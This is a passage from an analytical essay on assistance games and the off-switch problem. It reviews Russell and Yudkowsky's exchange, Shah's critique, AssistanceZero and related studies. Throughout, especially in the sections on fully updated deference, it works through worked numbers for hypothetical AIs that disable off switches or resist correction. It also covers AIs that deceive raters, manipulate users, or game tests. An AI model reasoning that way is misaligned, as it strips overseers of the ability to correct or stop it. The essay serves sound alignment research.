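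Hadfield-Menell had run into much the same difficulty with the maze. A person who conveys goals by code must first get the robot to use the right code, which turns what he called a preference specification problem into a "preference specification specification problem". He told AXRP that it wasn't clear this left him much better off in terms of risk. A forum writer who defended assistance games against the argument about fully updated deference was similarly unsure whether the approach was real conceptual progress or reduced a hard problem to an impossible one.

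### A restatement of which problem?

In the same forum discussion, Paul Christiano suggested that a critic could also object to CIRL by calling it a "problem restatement". On this view, it may be a reasonable way to tell AI researchers what the problem is without talking about robots killing people, but it should be compared with other statements of the problem, not with attempts to solve it. He wasn't sure that Yudkowsky held this view. Another participant agreed with the description and said that when discussing alignment with AI researchers, it had been very helpful to point to a precise mathematical object instead of a cluster of blog posts.

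This is close to how Hadfield-Menell and Shah describe the games, and it suggests a fairer test than asking whether CIRL solves alignment. The natural rival is the problem that Soares and colleagues posed in *Corrigibility*. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the two models of the world are very similar but make different assumptions about what the AI believes. The AI in the *Corrigibility* model cannot learn anything more about its utility function, and its environment has no human to learn from. The off-switch game includes such a human, who conveys information by pressing the switch. He thought that which result applied to future systems would depend on their beliefs.

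The two statements also differ in that CIRL is about how a machine can help someone whose goals it doesn't yet know, while *Corrigibility* is about how people can repair a machine that has the goals wrong. If CIRL is a restatement of the problem, it is unfair to accuse the people who proposed it of claiming a solution they didn't have. But this doesn't answer the critics' other complaint, that the hardest part of the problem goes unmentioned, because a restatement can omit that part too.

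### Russell's stronger claims

*Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's book for general readers, is less modest. Russell writes in the preface that the last part of the book suggests a way to ensure that machines remain beneficial to humans "forever". As Neth notes, he also calls the off-switch problem the core of the problem of control and treats the off-switch theorem as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". He reasons that people are in real trouble if a machine won't let them switch it off, and that if it will, they may be able to control it in other ways too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later chapter by Russell, describes uncertainty about human objectives as crucial to building "AI systems of arbitrary intelligence that are provably beneficial to humans".

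Russell's 2019 slides list "robot is provably beneficial" as a theorem beside a diagram of the off-switch game. Within the game, this means precisely that if the AI defers to a person who never errs, that person cannot be worse off than if the AI were switched off, whatever the AI believes about U. The theorem about deference completes the argument by showing that the AI has a reason to defer.

The result holds for an AI of any intelligence, but only because nothing in the model depends on how intelligent the AI is. A more intelligent AI in the game still has the same three options, and misleading the person is not one of them. Outside the game, a more intelligent AI has more options, which is what makes it more dangerous.

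Russell has qualified the claim himself. One set of his slides reads "Provably\* beneficial\* AI", with the asterisks in the original. On other slides, he followed the theorem with a list of ways to extend the basic theory, including to many humans and to humans who are not rational. Christiano also came away from a conversation with Russell with a milder impression of his view. As Christiano understood it, Russell accepted that inferring values might be hard in the limit, but thought that cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that people would always have a good enough method for the machines of the day. This is much weaker than a permanent guarantee, because the method would have to keep being improved in time. Christiano found Russell's view mostly plausible if alignment methods were only a stopgap for a brief period, or if AI itself did much of the cognitive science.

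Russell's group has also proposed using assistance games to train assistants. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, present the games as a promising alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's ratings of its behaviour. They say the games resolve drawbacks of that method, such as incentives to deceive, but acknowledge that researchers had explored them only in simple settings. Critics are therefore entitled to judge assistance games as a training proposal, not only as a tool for analysis.

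*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, extends the proofs from a single round to repeated games and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for them. It measures success by "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward the human and the assistant received and the total that the best pair of strategies would have received in hindsight. The assistant doesn't see the human's preferences, but after each round it observes the reward they both received. A real system would have to get that reward signal from somewhere. If it came from people's ratings, the assistant could raise it by misleading the raters, which is the problem Yudkowsky began with.

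The modest and strong claims are compatible if "provably beneficial" is read as a conditional. If a machine's payoff really was what people want, and the machine had a sound model of how their behaviour reflects what they want, it would benefit them in a mathematically precise sense. Hadfield-Menell could accept that and still say, as he did to Filan, that the theory gives no recipe for building the machine. Keeping the promise in *Human Compatible* to ensure that machines stay beneficial also requires that recipe, which neither the off-switch theorem nor the newer results provide.

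## A third view: sound theory that does not fit machines trained by deep learning

Rohin Shah gives that missing recipe as his reason for not working on assistance games. He calls them a pretty great framework and thinks most of the usual objections to CIRL are bad. His doubt is about applying the framework to deep learning, in which engineers train a large neural network instead of writing the program themselves. He has written that he would be pretty excited about pushing the framework forward if explicit planning or search algorithms looked like the way to very capable AI.

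### How training picks a program

In a planning program, an engineer can write down the assistant's beliefs about θ, the rule for updating them and the rule for choosing an action. A neural network has no such separate pieces. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of weights, which training adjusts to raise the score on the training examples. Shah describes this as a search over programs. Engineers choose the score that guides the search, but the intelligent thing is the program it finds, and they have constrained only its behaviour on the training inputs.

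For the safety that assistance games promise, the program itself would have to stay uncertain about what people want and narrow that uncertainty by watching them. Many other programs could earn the same score. Take the pie-baking robot again, and suppose that engineers train a network on thousands of simulated evenings. Alice always walks in at six, and the right pie on time earns 10. At least three programs would earn 10 every evening:

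- One keeps a probability for each filling and asks Alice because her answer is worth having.
- One makes the crust, asks whoever walks in first and uses the filling they name.
- One does whatever it predicts will make Alice say she is pleased.

The score does not favour the program that tracks Alice's wishes, because the programs behave differently only on evenings unlike the training ones. If a guest arrives before Alice, the program that asks whoever walks in will bake the guest's favourite. If the base burns, the program whose goal is for Alice to sound pleased has an incentive to hide the burn from her.

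The training objective, the score that training raises, can therefore differ from the learned goal, the one the network actually pursues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the goal that people give it is a poor stand-in for what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns the wrong lesson from its training. In the report's example of misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Assistance games are a remedy for misspecification, but a network could still misgeneralise from a perfectly specified goal.

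Training produces some programs more often than others with equal scores, and researchers have begun to measure this bias. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents were then trained on another object. Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. The training objective didn't specify what to do in these mazes, but the agents had fairly consistent preferences. A single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Shape usually affected the choice more than colour.

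The agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after the second round, even when the second goal didn't have them. If language models behave similarly, an assistance game added as the last stage of training might not replace what the earlier stages had taught. Generalizing from small networks in mazes to language models is a large step, but Brown and Young built a simple model that predicted preferences from training history quite accurately, so the goals a network learns may be more predictable than Shah's argument suggests.

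Shah's argument applies to any training objective, so it gives no reason to prefer human ratings to an assistance game. The objective still matters because it rules out some programs. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that rating single replies discourages an assistant from asking questions, whereas an assistance game rewards questions whose answers are useful later. But Shah says that anyone who wants to control which of the remaining programs training finds ends up rediscovering many of the research directions that other alignment researchers already pursue.

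### What Russell and Yudkowsky said about deep networks

In a 2022 Astral Codex Ten article, Scott Alexander described MIRI's version of the same worry. Training rewards a network for good outcomes, and Alexander saw no natural place in that process to insert uncertainty about what people want. He thought the same problem applied to other ideas, because nobody knows how to insert any idea. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that should maximise staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise, a goal that people can state in a sentence but have no way to give to a machine.

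Russell objected that this is true only of AIs based on deep learning. Future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program, because the combination works better or because developers choose it for the sake of alignment. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games such as chess and Go. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, but the program plays by searching a tree of possible moves, as older game programs did.

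Yudkowsky agreed that people can train some powerful and opaque systems that appear to pursue simple goals in a sharply defined artificial environment, if the training is at least as demanding and varied as the test. He then described two obstacles, which he called bars.

One obstacle is that a deep network may behave more strangely than a search program with the same goal. AlphaZero's kind of search may fall somewhere in between. Nobody knows whether the training method behind MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, would still keep a system to its goal if the system had general intelligence and could build other AIs.

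The other is that people can give such systems only goals defined on sensor data, such as the webcam images of paperclips in Yudkowsky's example, or on an environment that the programmers fully know. Yudkowsky allowed that human judges might help, if nobody could fool or destroy them and the system could learn from few enough examples. Even then, he said, the system's makers would not know what it was looking for in the way that the author of a search program knows what the program is looking for.

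Russell's reply is right within limits, but it depends on a guess about how people will build AI. Brown and Young describe frontier systems in 2026 as the product of several rounds of training, from predicting text to reinforcement learning. Nobody writes the goal of such a system into a search procedure.

### AssistanceZero

Russell worked with Laidlaw and others on a system of the kind he described. In their game, a person and an assistant build a house in Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. A player has over 20,000 possible actions, although few are valid at any moment. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one. The plans come from houses that people built for an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some back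 for testing. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but they warn that the task is then no longer an assistance game and that the change could be dangerous. The assistant may gain by keeping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself, so an engineering fix that looks sensible can remove the property that made the game attractive.

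AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do:

1. A network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: probabilities for the assistant's next action, an estimate of future reward, probabilities for each type of block at each place in the finished house, and probabilities for the person's next action.
2. A tree search tries out a possible action, draws a response from the predictions about the person, and calculates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
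3. The search repeats this many times and favours the actions that turn out best.
4. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggested actions match the results of the search, and its predictions match the real plan and what the person really did.

Suppose the network gives a 70% probability that an empty place should hold a plank. Ignoring later moves, placing the plank is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so the assistant should place it. At 40%, placing it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the assistant should wait and watch. Uncertainty about what the person wants is an explicit part of this system, as the theory requires, because the designers added an output for it. They trained that output on the true plan, which required a recorded θ for every training game.

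The choice of simulated person mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and tried eight ways of simulating them. Simulated builders trained only to maximise reward predicted real people's actions badly and built much too fast, while those that only copied the recordings built too slowly. Combining copying with search gave the best compromise. The table gives results on unseen houses with two of these simulated builders, one that only copies and one that also searches.

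| Simulated builder | Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people | None | 200 | – |
| Copies people | Best PPO version | 191 | 7% |
| Copies people | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
| Copies people and searches | None | 245 | – |
| Copies people and searches | Predicts the builder's next action | 240 | 2% |
| Copies people and searches | Same, then trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
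| Copies people and searches | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, once for practice and once under each of four conditions. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of AssistanceZero's behaviours looked like the deference described in the theory. For example, if it had made the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, AssistanceZero removed the rest.

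Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full training on human ratings, the method they hope to replace. They thought it would be too hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, so they used the imitation-trained assistant as a substitute. The gap in the table therefore partly reflects the difference between long-term planning and imitation.

One of their checks bears directly on Shah's argument. After training, they switched off the search and had the assistant act on the network's suggestions alone. It did just as well, building 27.3% of the house compared with 27.0% with the search on. A plain network can therefore learn to act like a planner, which reduces the computation an assistant needs but is less welcome to anyone relying on the planner for safety. While the search runs, an engineer can read the probabilities for the house and know that the actions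 depend on them. Once it is off, the score doesn't show whether the network still uses such probabilities internally.

AssistanceZero also leaves both of Yudkowsky's obstacles unresolved. The software has exact data on every block, and the goal is a grid of blocks, so the system never has to pursue a goal about a world beyond its sensors. The system is nowhere near able to build other AIs. It supports Russell's claim that a hybrid can play assistance games, but in the sort of environment where Yudkowsky had already agreed that training can work.

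*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that a human and an assistant who learn separately can, in the long run, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. But the proof assumes that the human also follows a prescribed algorithm. The bound is on the pair's reward, so we can infer little from it about what a trained network would pursue in other settings.

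### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to do the same with a chatbot. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task, shown to the simulated user but not to the assistant. Another language model would read the description and judge whether the conversation completed the task, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so that the assistant gains by finding bugs the user would miss.

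In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had already trained a small model (8 billion parameters) in much this way, though without the vocabulary of assistance games. They scored each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and checking how well the result met a goal that only the simulated user had been told. The model learned to ask more questions. On hard maths problems it was right 16.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the same model when they told it to be proactive instead of training it. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%.

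The choice of simulated user matters here too. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, hiding the user's intent from the assistant but not from the judges. When a language model played the user, the assistant's score in conversations with that same simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The gain did not carry over to real people. In a study with 283 participants, they preferred this assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant whose simulated user was a model trained on real people's messages to the untrained version 58.1% of the time.

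*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes the danger that an assistant in such setups learns to win the simulator's approval instead of doing the task. A judge that knows the true goal gives some protection, but the assistant can learn to win the judge's approval instead. Suh and colleagues used different judges for benchmark tests than for training because an assistant can overfit to the biases of the judges that trained it. Yudkowsky's obstacle about sensor data also applies here, since the judge sees a transcript and not whether the user's life went better.

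Methods that use less computing can lose even that protection. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user's hidden evaluation of the assistant. This needs no separate judge, so it cuts the computing for a training run by more than half. But rewarding the assistant for the user's satisfaction is a step back towards training on user feedback, and language models trained on such feedback have learned to manipulate users.

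In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) avoid guessing the goal. Their coding assistant learns to fill in the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer faces a real choice. To find those points, they take code that people wrote and keep the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. Ellis and colleagues consider the approach a special case of assistance games, in which a person's power to affect what happens next stands in for their unknown reward. The assistant leaves more decisions to the person, but its reason differs from the one in the off-switch game because it has no beliefs about θ that a correction could change.

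Language models without special training don't reliably reason as the theory prescribes. Filbry (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a conversation, though they do far better when they can reason at length and run code. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models saw a person's plan and some of the person's goals, and had to identify the rest. None of them asked a question, though the instructions to give an answer may have discouraged it. Better reasoning will probably correct the errors in calculation, but a model that can calculate what someone probably wants need not use the result to serve them.

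### How to test the learned goal

These studies measured how much the assistants helped. To find out which goal an assistant has learned, researchers would have to train it in settings where several goals earn the same score, then test it in settings where those goals lead to different actions.

A first test could use Minecraft. If the simulated person always noticed and removed wrong blocks, an assistant that wanted the right house would get about the same reward as one that wanted its own blocks to stay up. The researchers could then give the assistant a chance to wall the person in. While it was unsure of the plan, an assistant that wanted the right house would leave the person free to correct it, but one that wanted its blocks to stay up would have a reason to build the wall. Brown and Young's mazes show that such a test is practical with many agents and hundreds of new situations. It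 would be worth running the test with the search on and off, and with the assistance game added after other training, as it would be in a language model.

In a further test, researchers could change the assistant's beliefs directly. If they made the network's internal estimate of the plan certain, the theory predicts that the assistant would stop waiting for the person. If its behaviour stayed the same, its earlier caution was probably not caused by uncertainty about the goal.

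A bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one. An assistant that walled people in would clearly have learned the wrong goal, but one that didn't might still fail in a situation nobody had tried, and a sufficiently capable one might pass because it recognised the test. Yudkowsky's worry is about what happens as ability grows, so results from a series of increasingly capable networks would be more informative than a pass from any one of them.

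## Does an AI still accept shutdown once it has learned all it can?

Suppose an assistant passed those tests and really did track its uncertainty about what people want. Critics of assistance games think it could still be dangerous, because that uncertainty is its only reason to accept shutdown, and it can remove the uncertainty by learning. This is called the problem of fully updated deference. The AI in Arbital's essay on the problem reasons exactly as the theory prescribes, so the objection would hold even if engineers could implement the theory perfectly.

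### Learning as an alternative to shutdown

The AI in the essay thinks one of three utility functions, U1, U2 or U3, is right. It has a reason to accept shutdown if two conditions hold. The first is that no single outcome is close to the best under all three functions, so guessing wrong leads to a much worse outcome. The second is that people act as if they know which function is right, so what they do after switching the AI off will turn out fairly well by that function.

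In an example with invented numbers, the three functions are equally likely, and the AI scores 10 for optimising the right one and 0 for optimising a wrong one. People are less capable, but they pursue the right function, so they score 6 whichever one it is.

| The AI's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess, and optimise one of the three | 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3 |
| Accept shutdown | 6 |
| Resist, learn which function is right, then optimise it | 10 − the cost of learning |

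If the AI had to choose between guessing and shutting down, it would shut down, which is the case for relying on uncertainty. The case is stronger when the list of possible functions is longer, since a guess among 100 equally likely functions is worth only 0.1. It also holds after some learning. In Arbital's story, the AI has started to optimise U1 when it sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and it concludes that U1 is wrong. A guess between the other two functions is worth 5, which is still less than the 6 from shutting down.

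But the AI can also avoid being shut down, gather all the evidence it can about which function is right, and then act. This is worth more than 6 unless learning and any resistance it requires reduce the payoff by more than 4. A longer list lowers the value of guessing but not of knowing, so it helps here only by making that reduction larger. A more able AI has even less reason to defer. If it could earn 100 with the right function while people still earned 6, it would defer only if the reduction were more than 94.

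The AI would be more willing to accept shutdown if it doubted its own learning. If it expected to identify the right function only 60% of the time, resisting would be worth 6 minus whatever value it lost by learning, so it would accept shutdown if it lost any. Neth notes that an AI might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences, but he counts this as a reason it might not defer, because an AI that distrusts what it learns from people may also see little point in asking them.

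### When the right answer is not on the list

So far, the AI's resistance has benefited people. If learning reduces the payoff by 1, they end up with 9 by their own standards, compared with 6 if the AI had shut down.

Now suppose people's true values are none of U1, U2 and U3. By their true values, people still get 6 if left to themselves, but they get 0 if an AI optimises any of the three. The AI reasons exactly as it did in the case where resisting helped people. It expects 9 from resisting and 6 from shutting down, so it resists, and people get 0.

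In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates this with a story about an AI that has come to want a universe full of paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but isn't sure what that colour is. The people trying to switch it off argue that if they were in charge, they would at least make a lot of things in the right colour, and that the AI cares more about colour than about paperclips. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI was really uncertain about what people wanted and they answered truthfully, but learning the colour didn't correct its goal of filling the universe with paperclips.

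Arbital's general version concerns the rule that designers give an AI for turning evidence into a goal. Let T be the goal that the rule would yield after the AI has collected all the evidence it reasonably can. The AI may still be uncertain then, but if it cannot reduce that uncertainty, it will weigh the remaining possibilities by their probabilities and maximise the average, which is itself a single fixed utility function. A sufficiently intelligent AI would therefore accept or resist correction much as if its goal had been T from the start. It would also resist any attempt to edit the rule, because a different rule would lead to a different goal.

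A difference between T and what people want does not always lead to conflict. The same outcome may be best by both standards. The AI may have a limited task that leaves the rest of the world alone. People may find the result good enough not to object, or the AI may expect to lose more by resisting than by giving way. Arbital's essay includes all these exceptions, and they matter because the argument is about an AI that expects a large gain from getting its way.

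### Why the AI would resist before it has learned anything

An AI that can plan ahead will take into account what it is going to learn, so it may not defer even in an early period when it knows little. Suppose that learning takes a month and that its programmers are likely to press the switch in the second week. The AI expects a utility of 6 if it leaves the switch alone, and 10 minus the utility it loses by doing so if it disables the switch today. It doesn't need to know yet whether it will settle on U1, U2 or U3, because in all three cases it will want to be running at the end of the month.

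Arbital's essay argues from Bayesian reasoning that someone who can predict that the evidence will convince them of something should already believe it. If outsiders can foresee that the AI will end up wanting to run things without human interference, a sufficiently advanced AI can foresee it too, and will behave as if it had already finished learning. The essay suggests that human-level reasoning, or perhaps even less, would be enough to foresee this.

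The AI doesn't need to be confident that resistance will succeed. Suppose that learning doesn't lower the AI's payoff, that trying to block the switch lowers it by 1 whether or not it works, and that a failed attempt ends in an ordinary shutdown. Success is worth 9 and failure 5, compared with 6 for accepting shutdown, so the AI does better by resisting if its chance of success is above one in four. It would need better odds if people punished a failed attempt with something it regarded as much worse than shutdown. An AI with poor odds would leave the switch alone, but because it was too weak to resist rather than because it was uncertain about what people want.

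### Why hiding the answer does not help

Making people's behaviour uninformative would prevent the AI from ever finding out which function is right, but it would also remove the AI's reason to defer to them.

People earn 6 under each of the three functions because they would act differently in each case, so an AI that watched them closely enough could work out which function they were following. If people instead did the same thing in all three cases and still earned 6, the AI would learn nothing by watching, but it wouldn't need them either, because that course of action would be worth 6 under every function. The AI could take it too and, being more capable, could probably find one worth 7.

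Designers could also make the AI uncertain about something unrelated to human behaviour. People would then be guessing too. If they picked one of the three functions at random and earned 6 when they were right, shutdown would be worth 2 to the AI, while its own guess would be worth 3.3.

The argument does not cover cases where people do not yet know what they want and would find out only by living with the results for a long time. The AI could not learn this in advance from their behavior, so learning it might require large sacrifices. Even then, the AI might prefer to let people go on living with the results while it kept control of the off switch.

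### Russell and Yudkowsky on shutdown

Alexander sent his account of the argument to both sides in 2022 and published their answers. Russell first objected that the shutdown argument ignored how a Bayesian learner behaves. Such an AI starts with a weak prior and converges gradually. If it could learn nothing more, it could just maximise the average of the utility functions it still considered possible. As long as it can learn, it will generally act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Russell also objected to a diagram of an AI that was absolutely certain of something false, which he said should never happen.

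Yudkowsky answered that the AI's cautious phase ends when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty. Because the AI can foresee that point, he argued, it will defend itself beforehand. With the numbers from the example, an AI can stop deferring while it is still quite unsure. Suppose it has ruled out U1 and thinks U2 is right with probability 0.7. Any further way of finding out, including asking, would reduce the payoff by 3.5. Acting on U2 is worth 7, learning the answer first is worth 6.5, and shutdown is worth 6. The AI therefore acts, with a 30% chance of being completely wrong.

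Russell then turned to the off-switch game, where the AI never loses by announcing an action and letting a faultless human decide. In MIRI's example, he said, the action is "do nothing, keep observing", which the human can veto like any other. He could imagine the AI being unsure of getting permission, for instance because it was using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. He asked what the issue was if observing was guaranteed to be harmless, and he thought MIRI's argument failed if it wasn't.

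He is right within the model. Suppose the AI in the example proposes to keep learning and people decide whether it should. If they know which function is correct and never make mistakes, they will agree when learning reduces their payoff by less than 4, since they still get more than 6, and refuse when it reduces their payoff by more. Asking therefore always gives the AI the better of the two results, so it cannot gain by disabling the switch.

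The reply fails when people refuse even though the loss from learning is less than 4. All three of the AI's hypotheses imply that they would be better off agreeing, so an AI that allows for any human error must conclude that they have made one, however rarely it expects people to err and however desperately they object. (If it allowed for no error, it would have given their refusal a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule is undefined for such events.) People whose true values are missing from the AI's hypotheses have an excellent reason to refuse, but this AI can't distinguish them from people who are confused. "Keep observing" may also be harmless only while it lasts, since people would object to what the AI will do afterwards.

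Russell thought this case had little to do with the off switch. He said an AI could be certain of a terrible goal only if someone had given it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe tiled with paperclips in one of three colours. He added that an AI that was only slightly wrong about what people want would still serve them far better than they could serve themselves.

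In his last answer, Yudkowsky dropped the assumption of certainty. He wrote that MIRI is concerned that any rule anyone knows how to state will end up with an average far from human values by the time more evidence is no longer worth gathering. Maximising that average, he wrote, would destroy everything people care about. He added that even if someone found a correct rule, an AI whose makers had left out one line of its code would not let them add it.

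Yudkowsky and Russell did not answer each other's strongest points. Yudkowsky did not explain why an AI with a sound model would refuse to ask, and Russell did not explain what would happen if people said no for a reason the AI couldn't represent. A PhD student at Russell's own centre, CHAI, wrote afterwards that assistance games fail when the designers get the prior or the updating rule wrong, which is precisely when people want the AI to listen and shut down. The student thought Russell's views were more nuanced than the exchange suggested, but also reported an informal survey at CHAI in which two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky.

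### What the off-switch paper had conceded

Arbital's argument follows the same steps that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned of for an AI that can learn from something other than the human's decision. They openly called this an important limitation in their paper's conclusion, but their theorem doesn't resolve the objection.

In their model, the incentive to defer fades quickly as the AI learns. Suppose the AI's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve centred on 10, and the human never errs. By their formula, letting the human decide is worth about 4 more than acting at once if the standard deviation is 20, about 0.8 if it is 10, and about 0.04 if it is 5. They prove that once the AI is certain of the value, it is willing to defer only to a human who makes no mistakes.

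The paper gives a partial defence in a footnote. An AI that knew exactly what people wanted could still lack some fact about the world and choose something they knew would be disastrous, so it would still have a reason to let them switch it off. This keeps the off switch useful for longer, but an AI that can learn people's goals by watching them can presumably learn most of the facts they know as well.

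In a podcast interview with Hadfield-Menell, Filan said that at some point the AI has learned everything it can from human behaviour, and the assistance game then becomes the situation described in the *Corrigibility* paper. Hadfield-Menell answered that this need not happen if preferences drift. Drift would give an AI a reason to keep watching people, though not necessarily to leave them in control of the off switch. Hadfield-Menell also said that if designers had set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty was truly gone, they would not need an off switch.

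He seemed less comfortable with this conclusion than Russell. He thought the results suggested that building systems that become fully rational agents in the limit was probably a mistake, and that managing goals might matter as much to intelligence as achieving them. Earlier in the interview, he had also argued that people can never tell a machine everything they want, because working that out takes time and effort and can be psychologically taxing. Even an ideal assistant would therefore always be somewhat uncertain about a person's goals. But if Yudkowsky is right about when an AI stops exploring, that uncertainty offers no protection, because the AI would act on its best guess once asking was no longer worth the effort.

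### Whether this is a separate problem

One forum post tries to break the problem of fully updated deference down into other problems. It first adds the true values to the AI's list of possible human values, since anyone who favours assistance games would insist on that. The AI then resists shutdown only if it believes that people would be worse off without it. If that belief is correct, people shouldn't want to shut it down; otherwise, the AI has made an ordinary mistake, which more capable AIs should make less often. The remaining problems are that the AI's prior could be wrong and that staying calibrated takes effort. Developers may select AIs for effective action more strongly than for true beliefs, so an AI that spends effort tracking its uncertainty could lose out to one that doesn't.

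This division of the problem is useful, and the worked example supports it, since resistance hurt people only when their values were missing from the list. But a commenter pointed out that what counts as a mistake depends partly on the rule the designers wrote. An AI that reasons perfectly from a bad rule makes no mistake by its own standards, so greater ability will not lead it to find one.

Paul Christiano's comment on the post explains why the argument mattered so much to people who already expected the prior to be wrong. Many researchers think it is very hard to write a procedure that would find the right values even with unlimited data. They hoped to avoid this problem by building an AI with somewhat wrong values and correcting it later. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about values does not let them do this, because the AI accepts correction only as far as its learning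 procedure is sound. The reply that everything works if the prior is right leaves these researchers with the problem they were trying to avoid.

Christiano still left room for optimism. It may be a long time before an AI has learned all it can, and AIs may do useful work before then. He also thought it very unlikely that realistic uncertainty about what people want would lead an AI to murder everyone, since people fairly obviously don't want that. And an AI might learn that accepting correction is one of the things people want from it, so designers wouldn't need to rely on its uncertainty to make it obey.

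Others think an AI should not defer to people forever. Rohin Shah finds it totally fine that an ideal assistant would not always let people turn it off. He argues that parents who wanted only what was best for their toddler would not kill themselves just because the toddler, in a rage, wished them dead. He also expects such an assistant to be very patient about learning. With billions of years to improve the universe, it could spend a thousand years learning one fact about human values if that fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed.

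As Shah says, his argument holds barring misspecification. A patient learner with the wrong hypotheses would spend the thousand years learning what colour the paperclips should be. Another researcher replied that there is much less margin for error with an AI nobody can switch off, and Shah agreed.

Another forum commenter goes further and calls it unreasonable to ask a rational agent to let people change its mind indefinitely. On this view, people will use up an AI's deference only if they waste it on unreasonable demands. Even an AI that believed it had finished learning should respond if frightened people gave it about 30 bits of evidence that it had gone wrong, meaning evidence it had given about a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing. It should think an incomplete list of hypotheses more likely than such a coincidence. A sensible person would react this way, but applying Bayes' rule to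 a fixed list only shifts probability among the hypotheses already on it. Someone would have to build in a way for the AI to recognize that its list is probably incomplete, and a way for it to come up with better hypotheses.

### What each side has to show

The critics need to show more than that a bad learning rule is possible. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on may be catastrophic, and he takes this to be the lesson of CIRL. Anyone who thinks an AI would ignore the request must assume that it will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. Thorstad wants critics to state and defend that assumption. He says an AI that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after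 they have begged it to stop.

As the worked example shows, a shutdown request can raise an AI's estimate of the danger only if the AI has some hypothesis on which continuing is dangerous. This defence therefore requires the critics to show that the learning rules people might use leave no such hypothesis with enough probability to matter, and that the AI would lose little enough by resisting to make it worthwhile. Yudkowsky's offer to show how any clearly stated rule would kill people is a challenge to the other side. Establishing that every such rule would do so would take a proof or a long run of failed proposals.

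Defenders have to show that a human objection would still give the AI a reason to shut down once it has learned all it can. According to Arbital's essay, this requires an AI that sees people reaching for the switch and infers that even its final, fully informed conclusion would be worse than leaving them to themselves. But an AI normally updates on new evidence and then trusts the result. The essay compares the required belief to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a traveller must choose between two cities after Death, an excellent predictor, has announced that whichever one they choose will be the wrong one. Similarly, the AI would have to believe that whatever it concludes will be wrong, unless it concludes that it should shut down. The essay leaves open whether any decision theory can make this work.

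Defenders could instead give the AI a reason to accept shutdown that does not depend on what it has left to learn. Thorstad notes that an AI might care about respecting people's requests, and not only treat them as evidence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) formally proposes two layers of utility, with the second used only to break ties in the first. The results about assistance apply to the second layer, so no amount of helpfulness can outweigh the first. The paper also argues that an AI must represent uncertainty to defer to people at all, and Arbital's essay likewise treats uncertainty about the goal as necessary but not sufficient. Defenders who take this route would still have to show how to build such a ranking into a machine, and that it would survive whatever the machine learned afterwards.

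## What happens when the AI's model of human reward contains an error?

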